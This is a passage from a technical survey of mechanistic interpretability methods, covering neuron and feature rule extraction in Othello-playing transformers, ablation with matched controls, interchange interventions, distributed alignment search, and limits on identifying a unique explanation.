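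*Navigating by Old Maps* gives no separate results for the three types of gate, so it doesn't show whether OR connections resolve conflicts as Chen and colleagues had hoped. The translation into clauses also replaces ADDER gates with ORs in a task the model should forget and with ANDs in a task it should keep. This cautious choice treats every contributor to the unwanted ability as something to remove and every contributor to the wanted one as something to preserve. But ADDER gates contributed most to GPT-2's output, and if the same is true of larger models, the measured conflicts may depend heavily on this simplification.

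## Rules fitted to neurons and features, then tested by switching them off

Labelling a connection as part of an AND or an OR gate shows how components combine, but not what any of them detects. To find that out, researchers usually run the network on many inputs, record when a unit such as a neuron is active, and look for a rule that predicts its activity. Then they switch the unit off and check whether the output changes in the cases that fit the rule. As with probes, only switching the unit off shows whether the output depends on it.

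Most of these studies grade a rule by its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both false alarms and misses. A rule scores 1 if the unit is active exactly when the rule holds. Studies of Othello-GPT number its eight layers from 0 to 7 and write neuron 421 in layer 1 as L1N421.

### A neuron for one column

Jennifer Lin, Jack Schonbrun, Adam Karvonen and Can Rager looked for such rules in Othello-GPT in 2024. A note from the same project, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, describes neuron L1N421 in detail. The squares involved are E1 to E4 in official notation (A4 to D4 in the note), which run from the top edge of the board to the centre.

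Early in one game, a player moved to E1. A probe gave no clear owner for E3 after layer 0, but clearly classified it as "theirs" after layer 1. Neuron L1N421 contributed about 37% of this change, and about 60% of the neuron's activation came from signals that E1 had just been played. The rule "if E1 was just played, mark the discs below it as theirs" therefore explains 20% to 25% of the change. The rule makes sense because a move on the edge often flips the discs below it, which then belong to the next player's opponent.

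In 50 games, the neuron followed a slightly more careful rule:

IF E1 was just played AND E2 is occupied AND E3 is occupied, THEN push E2, E3 and E4 towards "theirs"

E4 needs no condition because it is a centre square and always holds a disc. The rule of Othello is stricter, because discs flip only if the move outflanks them. In 13 of the 50 games, E2 or E3 did not end up as "theirs". In six of them, one of the two squares was empty and the neuron stayed inactive. In the other seven, both squares were occupied but at least one belonged to the next player, and the neuron was active anyway. It therefore changed the model's representation of the board correctly in 37 of the 44 games where it was active. Later layers corrected the seven mistakes by layer 4.

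The note also traces how L1N421 avoids the six other errors, at least for E2. A neuron in layer 0 activates if E1 is played before E2, and it suppresses L1N421. Three attention heads keep this layer 0 neuron off when E2 appears earlier in the list of moves. It is still unknown what suppresses L1N421 when E3 is empty.

These results come from adding up contributions, without switching anything off. Two other neurons in layer 1 supplied a further 30% of that layer's contribution to E3, and they also mark several squares below E1 as "theirs", so removing L1N421 alone might leave the final board unchanged.

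### Neurons for board patterns

Other neurons respond to the patterns that make moves legal. Lin and colleagues counted a neuron as "on" when its activation passed a threshold, and compared its behaviour with the board in 60,000 positions. They found 610 neurons in the second half of the network that each matched a group of board patterns for a single square with an F1 above 0.99. Such a neuron is on when any pattern in its group is present and off otherwise, so its rule is already an "or" of "ands". They excluded neurons that matched patterns for several squares, because a neuron that is always on would otherwise count as a perfect detector of all the patterns together.

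In layers 4 to 6, these single-square neurons covered 75.2% of all board patterns. Accepting any neuron with an F1 above 0.9 raised coverage to 90.6%. If these percentages are shares of all 1,036 patterns, coverage cannot exceed 92.7%, because the 76 patterns for the centre squares never apply. Neurons meeting the looser criterion would then cover 939 of the 960 patterns that can occur.

Switching off the pattern detectors one at a time had little effect, although coverage this high suggests that the network has one for nearly every pattern. In layers 3 to 6, ablating a neuron while one of its patterns was on the board lowered the probability of the corresponding move by an average of 1.5 percentage points. With ten legal moves, each should have a probability of about 10%, so most of that probability remained. The probability of each of the other squares rose by about 0.03 points.

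An effect this small is hard to interpret because a single ablation gives much the same result in three different cases. The square may be legal along a second line, which makes its legality overdetermined on the board itself. Several neurons may detect the same line, which is redundancy in the network. Or the neuron may contribute little.

In the last layer, ablating a pattern neuron instead raised the probability of its move by an average of 15 points, so these neurons lower the probability of legal moves. Lin and colleagues suspect that this comes from training, which rewards equal probabilities for all legal moves. A neuron that detects a pattern and lowers the move's score could cancel the extra score from a second complete line. Such a neuron could also hide the effect of ablations in earlier layers. If removing a detector in layer 5 makes a suppressor in layer 7 less active, the move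 regains some of the score it lost.

### Whether the network is a "bag of heuristics"

Lin and colleagues concluded from these findings that Othello-GPT had probably learned a "bag of heuristics" rather than a compact algorithm that treats every part of the board the same way. A bag of heuristics is a large collection of local rules that are each right most of the time and whose errors are corrected by other rules. L1N421 fits this description because its rule applies to only one column. The internal board also seems to be built through many separate corrections, because the probe's reading of a square often goes back and forth in layers 0 to 4 before it settles.

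The design of the network favours such a solution. A transformer can't update a finished board after each move, as a person following a game does, because a layer can use only what earlier layers wrote into the records of previous moves. The network completes the board for move 20 too late to use it as the starting point for move 21. It must work out most of each board afresh, within a few layers, from half-finished versions of earlier boards. Lin and colleagues could not rule out that it also uses a compact algorithm.

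In 2025, Jim Maar found evidence that Othello-GPT uses a single procedure for the whole board. Most of its attention heads read only the records of moves by one of the two players. Maar proposed that these heads copy the colour of each square from earlier records, giving more weight to recent moves and to moves that flipped the square. Colours calculated from this procedure alone matched those from the real attention layers for 82% of occupied squares on average, and for up to 97% at some combinations of layer, move and square. Singh and colleagues cite this work as an example of computation that their method of fitting rules to neurons cannot describe.

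Maar also tested whether individual neurons carry out the flips. Each rule in this test specified the disc at the far end of a line, a direction and the number of discs to flip. Maar assigned neurons to rules according to how much their average activation rose when the rule applied. For a given move, Maar then ablated every neuron except those assigned to the rules that applied. If these neurons did the flipping, the right discs should still have flipped. But the result was no better than ablating all the neurons, except in later layers, where so many neurons had a matching rule that few were ablated.

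Maar tested whether the matching neurons are sufficient without the rest, which is stricter than Lin and colleagues' ablations, which tested whether the output needs a neuron. The failure counts against the idea that each flip has its own clean detector. It is weaker evidence against a bag of heuristics, because rules that are often wrong depend on other neurons to correct them, and the test removed those neurons too. Maar calls the evidence mild because it concerns one set of rules and the code could contain a mistake.

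### From activations to an "or" of "ands"

Lin and colleagues compared neurons with patterns they already had in mind, whereas Singh and colleagues let an algorithm find the rule for each neuron. They described every position by yes-or-no facts about whether each square is mine, theirs or empty, which square was just played and which discs just flipped. They then trained a decision tree for each neuron, using 6,000 games, to predict the neuron's activation from these facts.

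A decision tree asks one question at a time, such as "Is A3 empty?", and the answer determines the next question. After at most four questions, it arrives at an endpoint with a predicted activation. The answers on the way to an endpoint form an "and". An automatic cutoff divides the endpoints into high and low activations, and the "or" of all paths to high endpoints is the neuron's rule in disjunctive normal form. For example, a neuron that detects a short diagonal would have this path:

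A3 is empty AND B4 is theirs AND C5 is mine

In layer 5, the trees had an R² above 0.7 for 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45%). They also did better than a weighted sum of a few facts, which cannot express an "and", and better than an older algorithm that learns lists of rules.

The four-question limit restricts which rules the trees can represent. A pattern with n opposing discs has n + 2 conditions, so a single path can cover at most two opposing discs. Of the 960 patterns that can occur, 532 fit this limit. The other 428 need at least five conditions, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their trees may miss neurons that follow these longer patterns. Missing them would barely lower the R², because long lines are rare in random games.

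Researchers can also use the rules to search for neurons. Given a query such as the diagonal above, Singh and colleagues' tool returns every neuron whose rule is true when those three facts hold. This helps with overdetermination because it identifies a set of neurons to switch off together.

The researchers replaced the activations of neurons with an R² above 0.7 with the trees' predictions, in several layers at a time but excluding layer 7. The network still predicted legal moves accurately, and its probabilities changed little. Removing the same neurons or setting them to their average activations sharply reduced performance, especially in layers 5 and 6. The trees therefore preserve most of what these neurons contribute.

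The test is more convincing for later layers than for early ones, because the trees take the true board as input rather than the network's internal representation of it. A tree in layer 1 can use facts about flipped discs that the network has not yet computed, so replacing early neurons with trees may supply that information to the network. By layer 5, the internal representation is more than 99% accurate, so this advantage nearly disappears.

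### Ablation with a matched control

Singh and colleagues' main causal test compares two patterns that each make a move to the same square legal. Both are the shortest possible, with one opposing disc followed by one of the player's own. One lies on a diagonal and the other on a row or column, equally far from the centre. The researchers randomly choose one as the target and use the other as the control. They then look up the neurons for the target pattern and set them all to zero. If the rules are right, the move should lose its probability when the target pattern makes it legal, but not when the control pattern does.

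If both patterns are on the board, the control line keeps the square legal, so the ablation should have little effect, however well the neurons match the rule. Singh and colleagues therefore took only positions with exactly one of the two patterns from 500 games. The table gives the averages for all 60 playable squares and for the 48 outside the central 4×4 block.

| Effect on the move | Target pattern, 48 squares | Control pattern, 48 squares | Target pattern, 60 squares | Control pattern, 60 squares |
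|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop in probability (percentage points) | 6.2 | 3.1 | 5.7 | 3.1 |
| Falls below 10% of its original probability | 34.4% | 7.9% | 28.7% | 9.4% |
| Falls below 5% | 23.9% | 4.0% | 19.1% | 6.2% |
| Falls below 1% | 7.7% | 0.76% | 5.8% | 1.5% |

On the 48 outer squares, the move almost disappeared ten times as often with the target pattern as with the control, but the average drop in probability was only twice as large. Switching off a whole set of neurons had about four times the effect that Lin and colleagues got by switching off single neurons, as one would expect if several neurons support each pattern. This comparison is rough because the two experiments differ in other ways.

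The ablation lowered legal-move accuracy by 0.16 percentage points in the target positions. In one example, the score of a legal move dropped from 8.6 to 4.0, while the scores of illegal squares stayed near 2.2. The move lost most of its advantage but still ranked among the legal ones, so a yes-or-no measure would have shown no effect.

In about two thirds of the target positions on the outer squares, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability. Singh and colleagues conclude that the network has other mechanisms they are missing. But the moves may have kept their probability partly because other lines also made them legal. Each square has 15 to 18 patterns, and the filter they describe excludes only the shortest one in the control direction. A third line could still make the move legal, as could a line of two opposing discs in the control direction. In such positions, even a perfect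 ablation of the target neurons should leave the move's probability almost unchanged.

The matched control reduces the problem of the "or" but doesn't remove it. A stricter version would use only positions where the target pattern is the sole reason the move is legal. Anyone who knows the rule can identify these positions. If the network still predicted the move there after the intervention, the cause would have to lie in the network. Adding positions with exactly one other complete line would then show whether that line is enough to preserve the prediction.

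On the 12 squares around the centre, the ablation pushed moves below 5% of their original probability more often in the control positions than in the target ones, if both sets of averages come from the same runs. Extra lines can't explain this reversal, because they would only weaken the effect. Singh and colleagues suggest that behaviour is shared more widely among these squares. A neuron that responds to both patterns would appear in the search for either, and ablating it would harm both.

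### Sparse features in a smaller Othello network

Many neurons respond to several unrelated properties, so a short rule fits them badly. Sparse features are meant to separate these properties. In *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Zhiyuan Zhang (2026) trained a six-layer transformer on 5.7 million random Othello games on a 6×6 board and extracted sparse features in two ways. Transcoders replace a layer's neurons with 8,192 units, only a few of which are active at a time. Sparse autoencoders re-express the network's internal state after each layer in the same way. With either kind inserted at any layer, at least 99.3% of the network's top predictions were legal moves, compared with 99.6% originally.

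Zhang then fitted a decision tree to each feature, with about 700 yes-or-no facts to choose from and up to ten questions per path.

| Layer | Transcoder features, F1 above 0.99 | Transcoder features, F1 above 0.90 | Autoencoder features, F1 above 0.99 | Autoencoder features, F1 above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.1% | 84.9% | 35.8% | 50.2% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 75.7% | 28.2% | 61.1% |
| 2 | 10.4% | 67.5% | 20.7% | 63.8% |
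| 3 | 4.9% | 48.7% | 15.4% | 63.5% |
| 4 | 4.1% | 57.6% | 10.2% | 59.1% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 70.8% | 6.8% | 43.3% |

The share of features with a nearly perfect rule falls steadily with depth. Zhang concludes that early layers hold simple facts, while later layers check flanked lines in several directions, which is harder to break into single rules. But the share doesn't fall steadily at the looser threshold, where the last layer's transcoder features do better than those of layers 2 to 4. Zhang cautions that most of these rules come from deep trees that people can't easily understand.

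Some of the decline may come from the list of facts the trees can use. Many of the early features mean "this square has not been played yet", which is on the list, so a tree can check it with one question. The list lacks "this square is legal along this diagonal", so a tree has to assemble that from facts about several squares. Zhang also tried random forests, which combine 100 trees, but they rarely did much better than one tree. Neither method reached an F1 of 0.9 for 13% of transcoder features and 20% of autoencoder features, which Zhang attributes to missing facts.

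The F1 scores may also overstate how well the rules work in ordinary games, because Zhang trained the trees on equal numbers of positions where a feature was active and inactive. Suppose a feature is active in 1% of positions, and its rule catches 99% of these but also wrongly includes 1% of the others. The rule's F1 would be 0.99 on a balanced sample but 0.66 in ordinary games, where half of the positions that fit the rule would be false alarms.

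Zhang ran six causal tests, all in a single game of 32 moves. In the most striking one, Zhang swapped two features in layer 0 that record the latest move. The player had moved to C6, and the swap made the features indicate A4. The probability of F3, which only A4 would have made legal, rose from 0.05% to 14.1%. A4 would have left seven legal moves, so the correct probability is 14.3%. The probability of two moves that only C6 made legal fell from 12.7%, about half what it should have been, to 0.2%.

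A second test zeroed nine features in layer 4 that respond to an opposing disc on C2. If C2 held the player's own disc instead, A2 would become legal and C1 and D1 would become illegal. The probability of A2 rose from 0.02% to 7.4%, more than half of the 12.5% it should have on that board. But the combined probability of C1 and D1 fell only from 25.7% to 21.8%, when it should have fallen to zero. C1 and D1 were each legal only along a line through C2, so no other line could have kept them legal. The network must have had another source of information about C2. The same edit in layers 2 and 3 had almost no effect. Zhang attributes this to redundant features or recovery in later layers.

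Two further tests zeroed features that mean "this square has not been played yet". In one, B4 was legal along two lines on the fourth move, and zeroing the feature at that point alone cut the probability of B4 from 40.5% to 21.4%. The second line did not prevent the drop, because every set of conditions sufficient to make B4 legal requires the square to be empty.

The remaining tests are harder to interpret. Zeroing a layer 1 feature with a complicated rule improved the predictions, cutting the probability of an occupied square from 19.6% to 6.2%. A test on autoencoder features raised the probability of four moves from 20.0% to 34.1%, supposedly because the edited board made them legal. If they had been illegal before the edit, the network should not have assigned them a fifth of its probability.

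The six tests cover single squares, the latest move and one mixed feature. None switches off a feature for a complete board pattern. The tests therefore show that the network uses individual conditions of the rule, but not how it combines them.

### Probes for broken rules

Cao and colleagues studied legality as a whole, without looking for separate detectors. They replaced one move in Othello games with an illegal one, recorded the activations after layer 5 and used them to train probes for broken rules. The probe trained only to separate legal from illegal moves was right 89.0% of the time. The probe trained to also identify the broken requirement was right 77.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

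The weakest category was playing on an occupied square, which is surprising because emptiness is the simplest condition in the rule and the easiest for Zhang to find. One possible reason is that the probe reads the activations after the move, when the square holds a disc whether or not the move was legal.

They also found a way to detect illegal moves without labelled examples. After an illegal move, the activations tend to change less than usual from one move to the next. Given a legal and an illegal move, a detector based on the size of this change scores the illegal one higher 68% of the time, or 75% when it uses features from the best sparse autoencoder they tried.

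The causal test that Cao and colleagues leave to future work would not by itself recover the "or". A direction that represents "legal" is the same whether one line or three support the move, so pushing activations along it would bypass the patterns.

### The same design in language models

Rules for language models can't refer to a board, so researchers have to write them in other terms. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of words to describe sparse features of GPT-2's attention heads. One feature in the first layer is active when "then" follows an earlier "If". Other features respond to many such pairs, so their rules join the pairs with "or". About 100 pairs were enough to describe a majority of the features well. As in Zhang's network, the rules fitted worse in later layers and needed more terms.

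They derived these rules from the weights of the attention heads, where they also found conditions that stop a feature from becoming active. A rule might promote "English" after "speaks" if a Canadian city appears earlier in the text, but suppress it if that city is Montreal. More than a quarter of the features in the first layer had a suppressor of this kind. People who interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most would easily miss the suppressor, because it is absent from those texts. Adding a word can switch a feature off, so these rules are not monotone, and the search for minimal sufficient sets could fail on them.

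In *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026) looked for rules that predict when switching a neuron off changes the model's answer, rather than when the neuron is active. They built on a finding by Nikankin and colleagues that language models do arithmetic with many partial rules. For example, some neurons respond to numbers ending in 0 and others to results within a certain range, and their combined effect produces the right answer.

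To avoid testing every neuron, Sovrano and colleagues ablate large groups and subdivide only those with a noticeable effect. This works well when a few neurons dominate. Ablating all the neurons they found made the models fail at least 97.6% of the sums they had previously got right, although removing so many influential neurons might harm other abilities too. Ablations also corrected up to 72.8% of the models' mistakes, which general damage to the models would not do.

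The method found 1,749 influential neurons across arithmetic and a second task, but only 399 had a rule whose predictions correlated strongly with the effect of ablation on new examples. It also misses neurons that can fully replace each other, because it counts a neuron only if removing it alone changes enough answers.

### A neuron's rule and the network's rule

The rule for when a neuron is active, the rule for when it matters and the rule for the network's decision can all differ. Suppose either of two neurons can raise the score for E3 enough to make the network predict the move. Neuron 1 is active if the line to the left or the line downwards is complete. Neuron 2 is active if the line downwards or the line to the right is complete.

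| Only complete line | Both neurons intact | Neuron 1 off | Neuron 2 off | Both off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | E3 predicted | Not predicted | E3 predicted | Not predicted |
| Down | E3 predicted | E3 predicted | E3 predicted | Not predicted |
| Right | E3 predicted | E3 predicted | Not predicted | Not predicted |

The network's rule is "left OR down OR right", which differs from the rule for either neuron. Switching off neuron 1 changes the prediction only if the left line is complete and the other two are not, so the rule for its effect needs a NOT that its activation rule lacks. A search for neurons that respond to the downward line would return both neurons. Switching both off would make the prediction fail when only the downward line is complete, as expected, but also in a control position where only the left line is complete. Neurons shared between lines in this way could explain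 some of the damage in Singh and colleagues' control positions.

L1N421 shows that a neuron can follow a rule that the network as a whole does not. The neuron marks discs as flipped when they have not flipped, but later layers correct the error, so the final board is right. Accurate rules for every neuron would therefore not be enough to explain the network's rule without an account of how the neurons' outputs add up and cancel.

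## Testing a proposed rule by exchanging internal values between inputs

Rules fitted to single neurons don't explain how the neurons' outputs combine. In another kind of experiment, researchers start with a proposed rule for the whole network, including its intermediate steps. They then look for each step inside the network and check whether the steps combine as proposed.

### Copying an intermediate result

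*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the method with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. Someone might propose that the network first computes S = x + y and then S + z. Written with a named variable for each intermediate result, this proposal is a causal model. The next step is to pair S with a location in the network that might hold it, such as a group of neurons.

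An interchange intervention tests the pairing with two inputs, a base such as (1, 2, 3) and a source such as (4, 5, 6). The network runs on both, then runs on the base again with the activations at the chosen location replaced by those from the source run. If the location holds x + y, the output should change from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If it holds only x, the output should be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9.

If the network's outputs match the causal model's for every pair of inputs and every variable, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network. Values are copied as in activation patching, but here the proposed rule gives a specific output for each swap, so it can fail in many more ways.

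Trained networks rarely match on every swap, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = swaps after which the network's output matches the causal model's / all swaps

This number needs a baseline. Many swaps shouldn't change the output, so even a location that does nothing can score well above zero.

### Learning which directions carry a variable

A variable may be spread over many neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a tiny example, a network that computes x₁ AND x₂ from inputs of 0 or 1:

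h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8

The network answers "true" when its output is above zero, which happens only for (1, 1). Suppose we pair x₁ with the neuron h₁ and copy h₁ from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1). If this pairing is right, the answer should become "true". But the output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the pairing is wrong, even though the network does compute an "and". The combination 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ equals x₁ exactly, and copying it instead gives an output of 0.08, or "true".

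Distributed alignment search finds such combinations automatically. It rotates the activations into new coordinates, replaces some of these coordinates with those from the source run, and rotates the result back. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation, but not the network's weights, to make the network's outputs match the causal model's as often as possible. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) applies this method to language models.

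Geiger and colleagues tried the search on a small network that classifies whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, so (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are both "true". The causal model has one variable for whether the first two objects are equal and another for whether the last two are. The search found an alignment with an accuracy of 1.00 in the first layer, while the best alignment that a brute-force search found using groups of whole neurons had an accuracy of only 0.60.

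To test whether the directions for "the first two objects are equal" encoded a combination of simpler facts, a second search looked within them for the identity of the first object. It scored about 0.51, no better than chance, so the network had apparently computed the equality itself.

A language model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another gave a different result. Its directions for "the first word implies the second" (as "dog" implies "mammal") also scored 1.00. But the search for word identities within those directions scored up to 0.98, so the network was storing the two words separately and had not yet compared them.

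The same could happen in Othello. Directions that store the states of D3 and C3 separately would pass a test for "the left line from E3 is complete", because copying both states also copies whether the line is complete. Only a second search within those directions would show that the network had not yet combined the two states.

### How Alpaca compares a price with two bounds

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied the method to Alpaca, an early language model with 7 billion parameters. They told it to say yes only if an item "costs between" two amounts, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and then gave it a price. Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time. They tested four causal models, all of which give the right answer for every price, so Alpaca's ordinary answers could not distinguish them.

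| Causal model | Intermediate variables tested | Highest accuracy | Accuracy with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | Whether the price is above the lower bound | 0.90 | About 0.50 |
| Both bounds | Whether it is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | About 0.50 |
| Midpoint | The midpoint of the two bounds | 0.70 | About 0.60 |
| Interval | The two bounds as a single unit | 0.72 | About 0.60 |

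The model with two yes-or-no variables joined by "and" did much better than the midpoint and interval models, but the lower-bound model scored slightly higher. The lower-bound model makes a smaller claim, which is compatible with the two-variable model because it leaves open how Alpaca checks the upper bound. It also has only one variable to locate, and Wu and colleagues attribute the difference in scores to the difficulty of aligning two variables at once. The case for the two-variable model is that it explains more of the computation with only slightly lower accuracy.

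The low scores of the other two models are not conclusive, because Wu and colleagues searched for variables only in the activations for the price and the words after it. If Alpaca kept the bounds in the activations for earlier words and retrieved them when needed, the interval model would score badly in the activations they searched, even though Alpaca used the bounds. The results do suggest that the activations from the price onwards carry the outcomes of the comparisons more than the bounds themselves.

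Swaps can also test the "and" in the rule, which real prices cannot do. A price cannot be both below the lower bound and above the upper one, so at least one of the two checks always succeeds. On real prices, "say yes if both checks succeed" therefore gives the same answers as "say yes if the two checks agree". But suppose the base price is 1.50 with bounds of 2.50 and 7.50, so only the lower-bound check fails, and the source price is 9.50 with bounds of 3.50 and 8.50, so only the upper-bound check fails. Copying only the upper-bound check from the source run into the base run makes both checks fail. The "and" rule then gives "no" and the "agree" rule gives "yes".

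With random prices and bounds, only about one swap in 16 would distinguish the two rules like this. An overall accuracy of 0.86 is therefore weak evidence for "and" over "agree". Accuracy on those swaps alone would be much stronger evidence.

The alignments remained accurate when Wu and colleagues changed the task. An alignment trained on bounds of 5.49 and 8.49 had an accuracy of 0.95 on bounds of 2.51 and 5.51. Adding irrelevant sentences to the prompt, or asking for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No", lowered the accuracy of the two-variable model only to 0.83. On questions that Alpaca had answered wrongly, the accuracy was 0.71, which suggests that the model often made the same comparisons and went wrong afterwards.

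The same search on an untrained network of the same size reached at most 69% accuracy, compared with 66% for always giving the most common answer. That accuracy fell to 0% in all of these transfer tests.

### A version for two lines in Othello

For E3, the natural causal model has one variable for each line:

left = D3 is theirs AND C3 is mine

down = E4 is theirs AND E5 is mine

E3 is legal = left OR down

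(E3 is empty throughout, and the other lines are incomplete.) A useful rival gives the same answer on every board but uses a different second variable:

down only = down AND NOT left

E3 is legal = left OR down only

Under the rival rule, the network computes both variables directly from the squares, and the downward line counts only when the left line is incomplete. Swapping internal values can distinguish the two rules even though they predict the same legal moves. The opening C4, C3, D3 produces all the boards required for the test. After C4, E3 is legal for White along the downward line only. After C3, it is illegal for Black. After D3, it is legal for White along both lines.

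| Base run | Source run | Variable copied | E3 under "left OR down" | E3 under the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4, C3, D3 | C4 | First (left) | Legal | Illegal |
| C4 | C4, C3, D3 | Second | Legal | Illegal |
| C4, C3 | C4, C3, D3 | Second | Legal | Illegal |
| C4, C3 | C4, C3, D3 | First (left) | Legal | Legal |
| C4 | C4, C3 | Second | Illegal | Illegal |

In the first row, copying "left is incomplete" into the position with two lines means that only the downward line still supports the move. Under the rival rule, the second variable was already off because the left line was complete, so nothing supports the move after the swap.

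The first two rows alone can't adequately test "left OR down", because E3 should stay legal in both under that rule, which would also happen if the swap did nothing. In the third row, an illegal move should become legal under the same rule. The last two rows don't distinguish between the rules, but they check that the chosen directions can switch the move on and off.

These two rules predict different results only for swaps involving a board with both lines complete. Suppose each line is complete on one board in five, independently of the other, and the network follows "left OR down" perfectly. With randomly chosen boards, the rival rule would still predict the results of 96.8% of single-variable swaps correctly, and a swap that did nothing would give the expected output 74% of the time. Average accuracy can therefore obscure overdetermination, just as single ablations can. The experimenter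 should choose pairs of boards on which the rules differ and report those results separately.

### Pathways that are normally inactive

A swap can produce the right answer by a route that the network never uses in ordinary runs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how with a network that copies a number x to its output through three hidden units:

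h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 2h₂ + h₃

The third unit, h₃, carries the number. The first, h₁, has no effect on the output, and the second, h₂, could affect it but is zero in every normal run. Suppose we copy the value along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally from a run on 5 into a run on 1. The hidden units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is exactly the output the swap should produce if that direction carried the number, even though h₃ hasn't changed. Along this direction, the two inputs differ only in h₁, which doesn't affect the output, but the swap transfers part of that difference to h₂, which does.

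Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, in which the model has to complete a sentence with the name that appears only once. The variable is the position of the repeated name. They searched for it both in one layer's neurons and in the residual stream, the running sum that all layers read from and add to. They measured the percentage by which a swap reduced the gap between the two names' scores, where 100% closes the gap and more than 100% reverses it.

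| What the swap replaces | Average change in the gap | Answers that change |
|---|---|---|
| All the neurons in the layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| One learned direction in those neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| That direction without the part that has no effect downstream | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One learned direction in the running record | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| That direction without the part that has no effect downstream | 127.5% | 63.1% |

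Replacing the neurons' values along the learned direction has a much larger effect than replacing all of their values, and most of that effect depends on a part of the direction that the rest of the network doesn't use. The direction in the running record keeps nearly all of its effect when the corresponding part is removed.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this test also rejects genuine directions. In the three-unit network, everyone agrees that h₃ carries the number. But part of the h₃ direction does not affect the output, since raising h₃ by 2 and lowering h₂ by 1 changes nothing. Without this part, a swap from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5. They also consider an accuracy of 4.2% a plain failure to find the variable, and criticize a second experiment, on factual knowledge, for training each direction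 on a single pair of facts.

The objection is right that the test fails as a general definition. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that, in the three-unit network, choosing different coordinates would swap the roles of the genuine and misleading directions. The comparison with the whole layer is harder to dismiss. If the learned direction carried the name's position in ordinary runs, replacing all the layer's neurons should have had a similar effect to replacing that direction alone, unless another direction in the layer cancelled it. Either way, the layer as a whole contributes little to the answer.

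The two groups agree about where the information is. Wu and colleagues' own search reached about 70% in the running record at the same layer, and 4% in that layer's neurons. Each of the layer's attention heads scored 0% when searched alone, so a study of single heads would have missed the variable. The two most important heads together scored less than 20%, and accuracy kept rising as the researchers added more heads.

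Any direction that works is enough for controlling a model's output, but not for finding the rule the network normally follows, because the swap may have created the mechanism it appears to reveal. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers should state the assumptions behind their causal claims, including the assumption that an intervention does not activate a dormant parallel circuit.

### Several explanations that pass the same tests

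Even a perfect score may not single out one rule. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could check a huge number of possible explanations. One network learned XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. There are many ways to compute XOR, such as "a or b, but not both" or "a without b, or b without a".

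Researchers tested two candidate algorithms on a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, looking for ways to pair each algorithm's variables with neurons that gave perfect interchange accuracy. They found 159 such pairings, including some for each algorithm. They also worked in the opposite direction, first finding parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own and then assigning a logical operation to each neuron. They found 85 such parts, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each.

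As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect pairings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect pairing.

A wrong explanation can pass this test unusually easily on a network with two binary inputs, however. Apart from some added noise, the network has four possible inputs, so there are only 16 pairs of base and source on which the explanation could fail. Othello has vastly more boards. Méloux and colleagues also found fewer explanations when they trained a network on several logical functions at once, up to about four. This is mildly encouraging for Othello-GPT, which has to evaluate 60 squares with the same activations.

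But they point out that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks has to show why. In a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 circuits that reproduced the final layers' output. The whole network therefore has either no valid circuit or at least that many.

One response is to accept several explanations as long as they predict the network's behaviour and allow people to control it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) takes the related view that the evidence identifies a class of equally well-fitting explanations rather than a single true one. For E3, such a class might contain both the "or" of two lines and the equivalent "and" over the four breaking pairs. Both formulas would predict the same legal moves, but the choice between them would affect which neurons to edit.

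Méloux and colleagues also consider stricter criteria. In their experiments, preferring simpler explanations did not narrow the candidates to one. They are more hopeful about requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network and give a causal reason for any part it leaves out. This would help with the two rules for E3, since anyone proposing a rule that mentioned only the left line would have to explain why the neurons for the downward line do not matter.

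### How flexible the mapping can be

Distributed alignment search uses rotations, which are linear. Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this, and some networks may store variables in nonlinear ways. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction the test becomes empty. Any algorithm for a task then matches any network that solves it, under four further assumptions:

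- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- Some setting of each layer's activations produces each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons in the right order to pair with the algorithm's variables.

Because every input produces distinct activations, a sufficiently flexible mapping can identify the two inputs, compute the algorithm's output after the swap itself, and set activations that make the network produce that output.

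Sutter and colleagues showed that this also happens in practice. They used an invertible neural network as the mapping and tested a simple algorithm for the indirect object task on the Pythia family of language models. The accuracy was 100% even for models with random weights, which cannot do the task. With a linear mapping, the accuracy stayed low in untrained models and rose roughly in step with the model's own performance.

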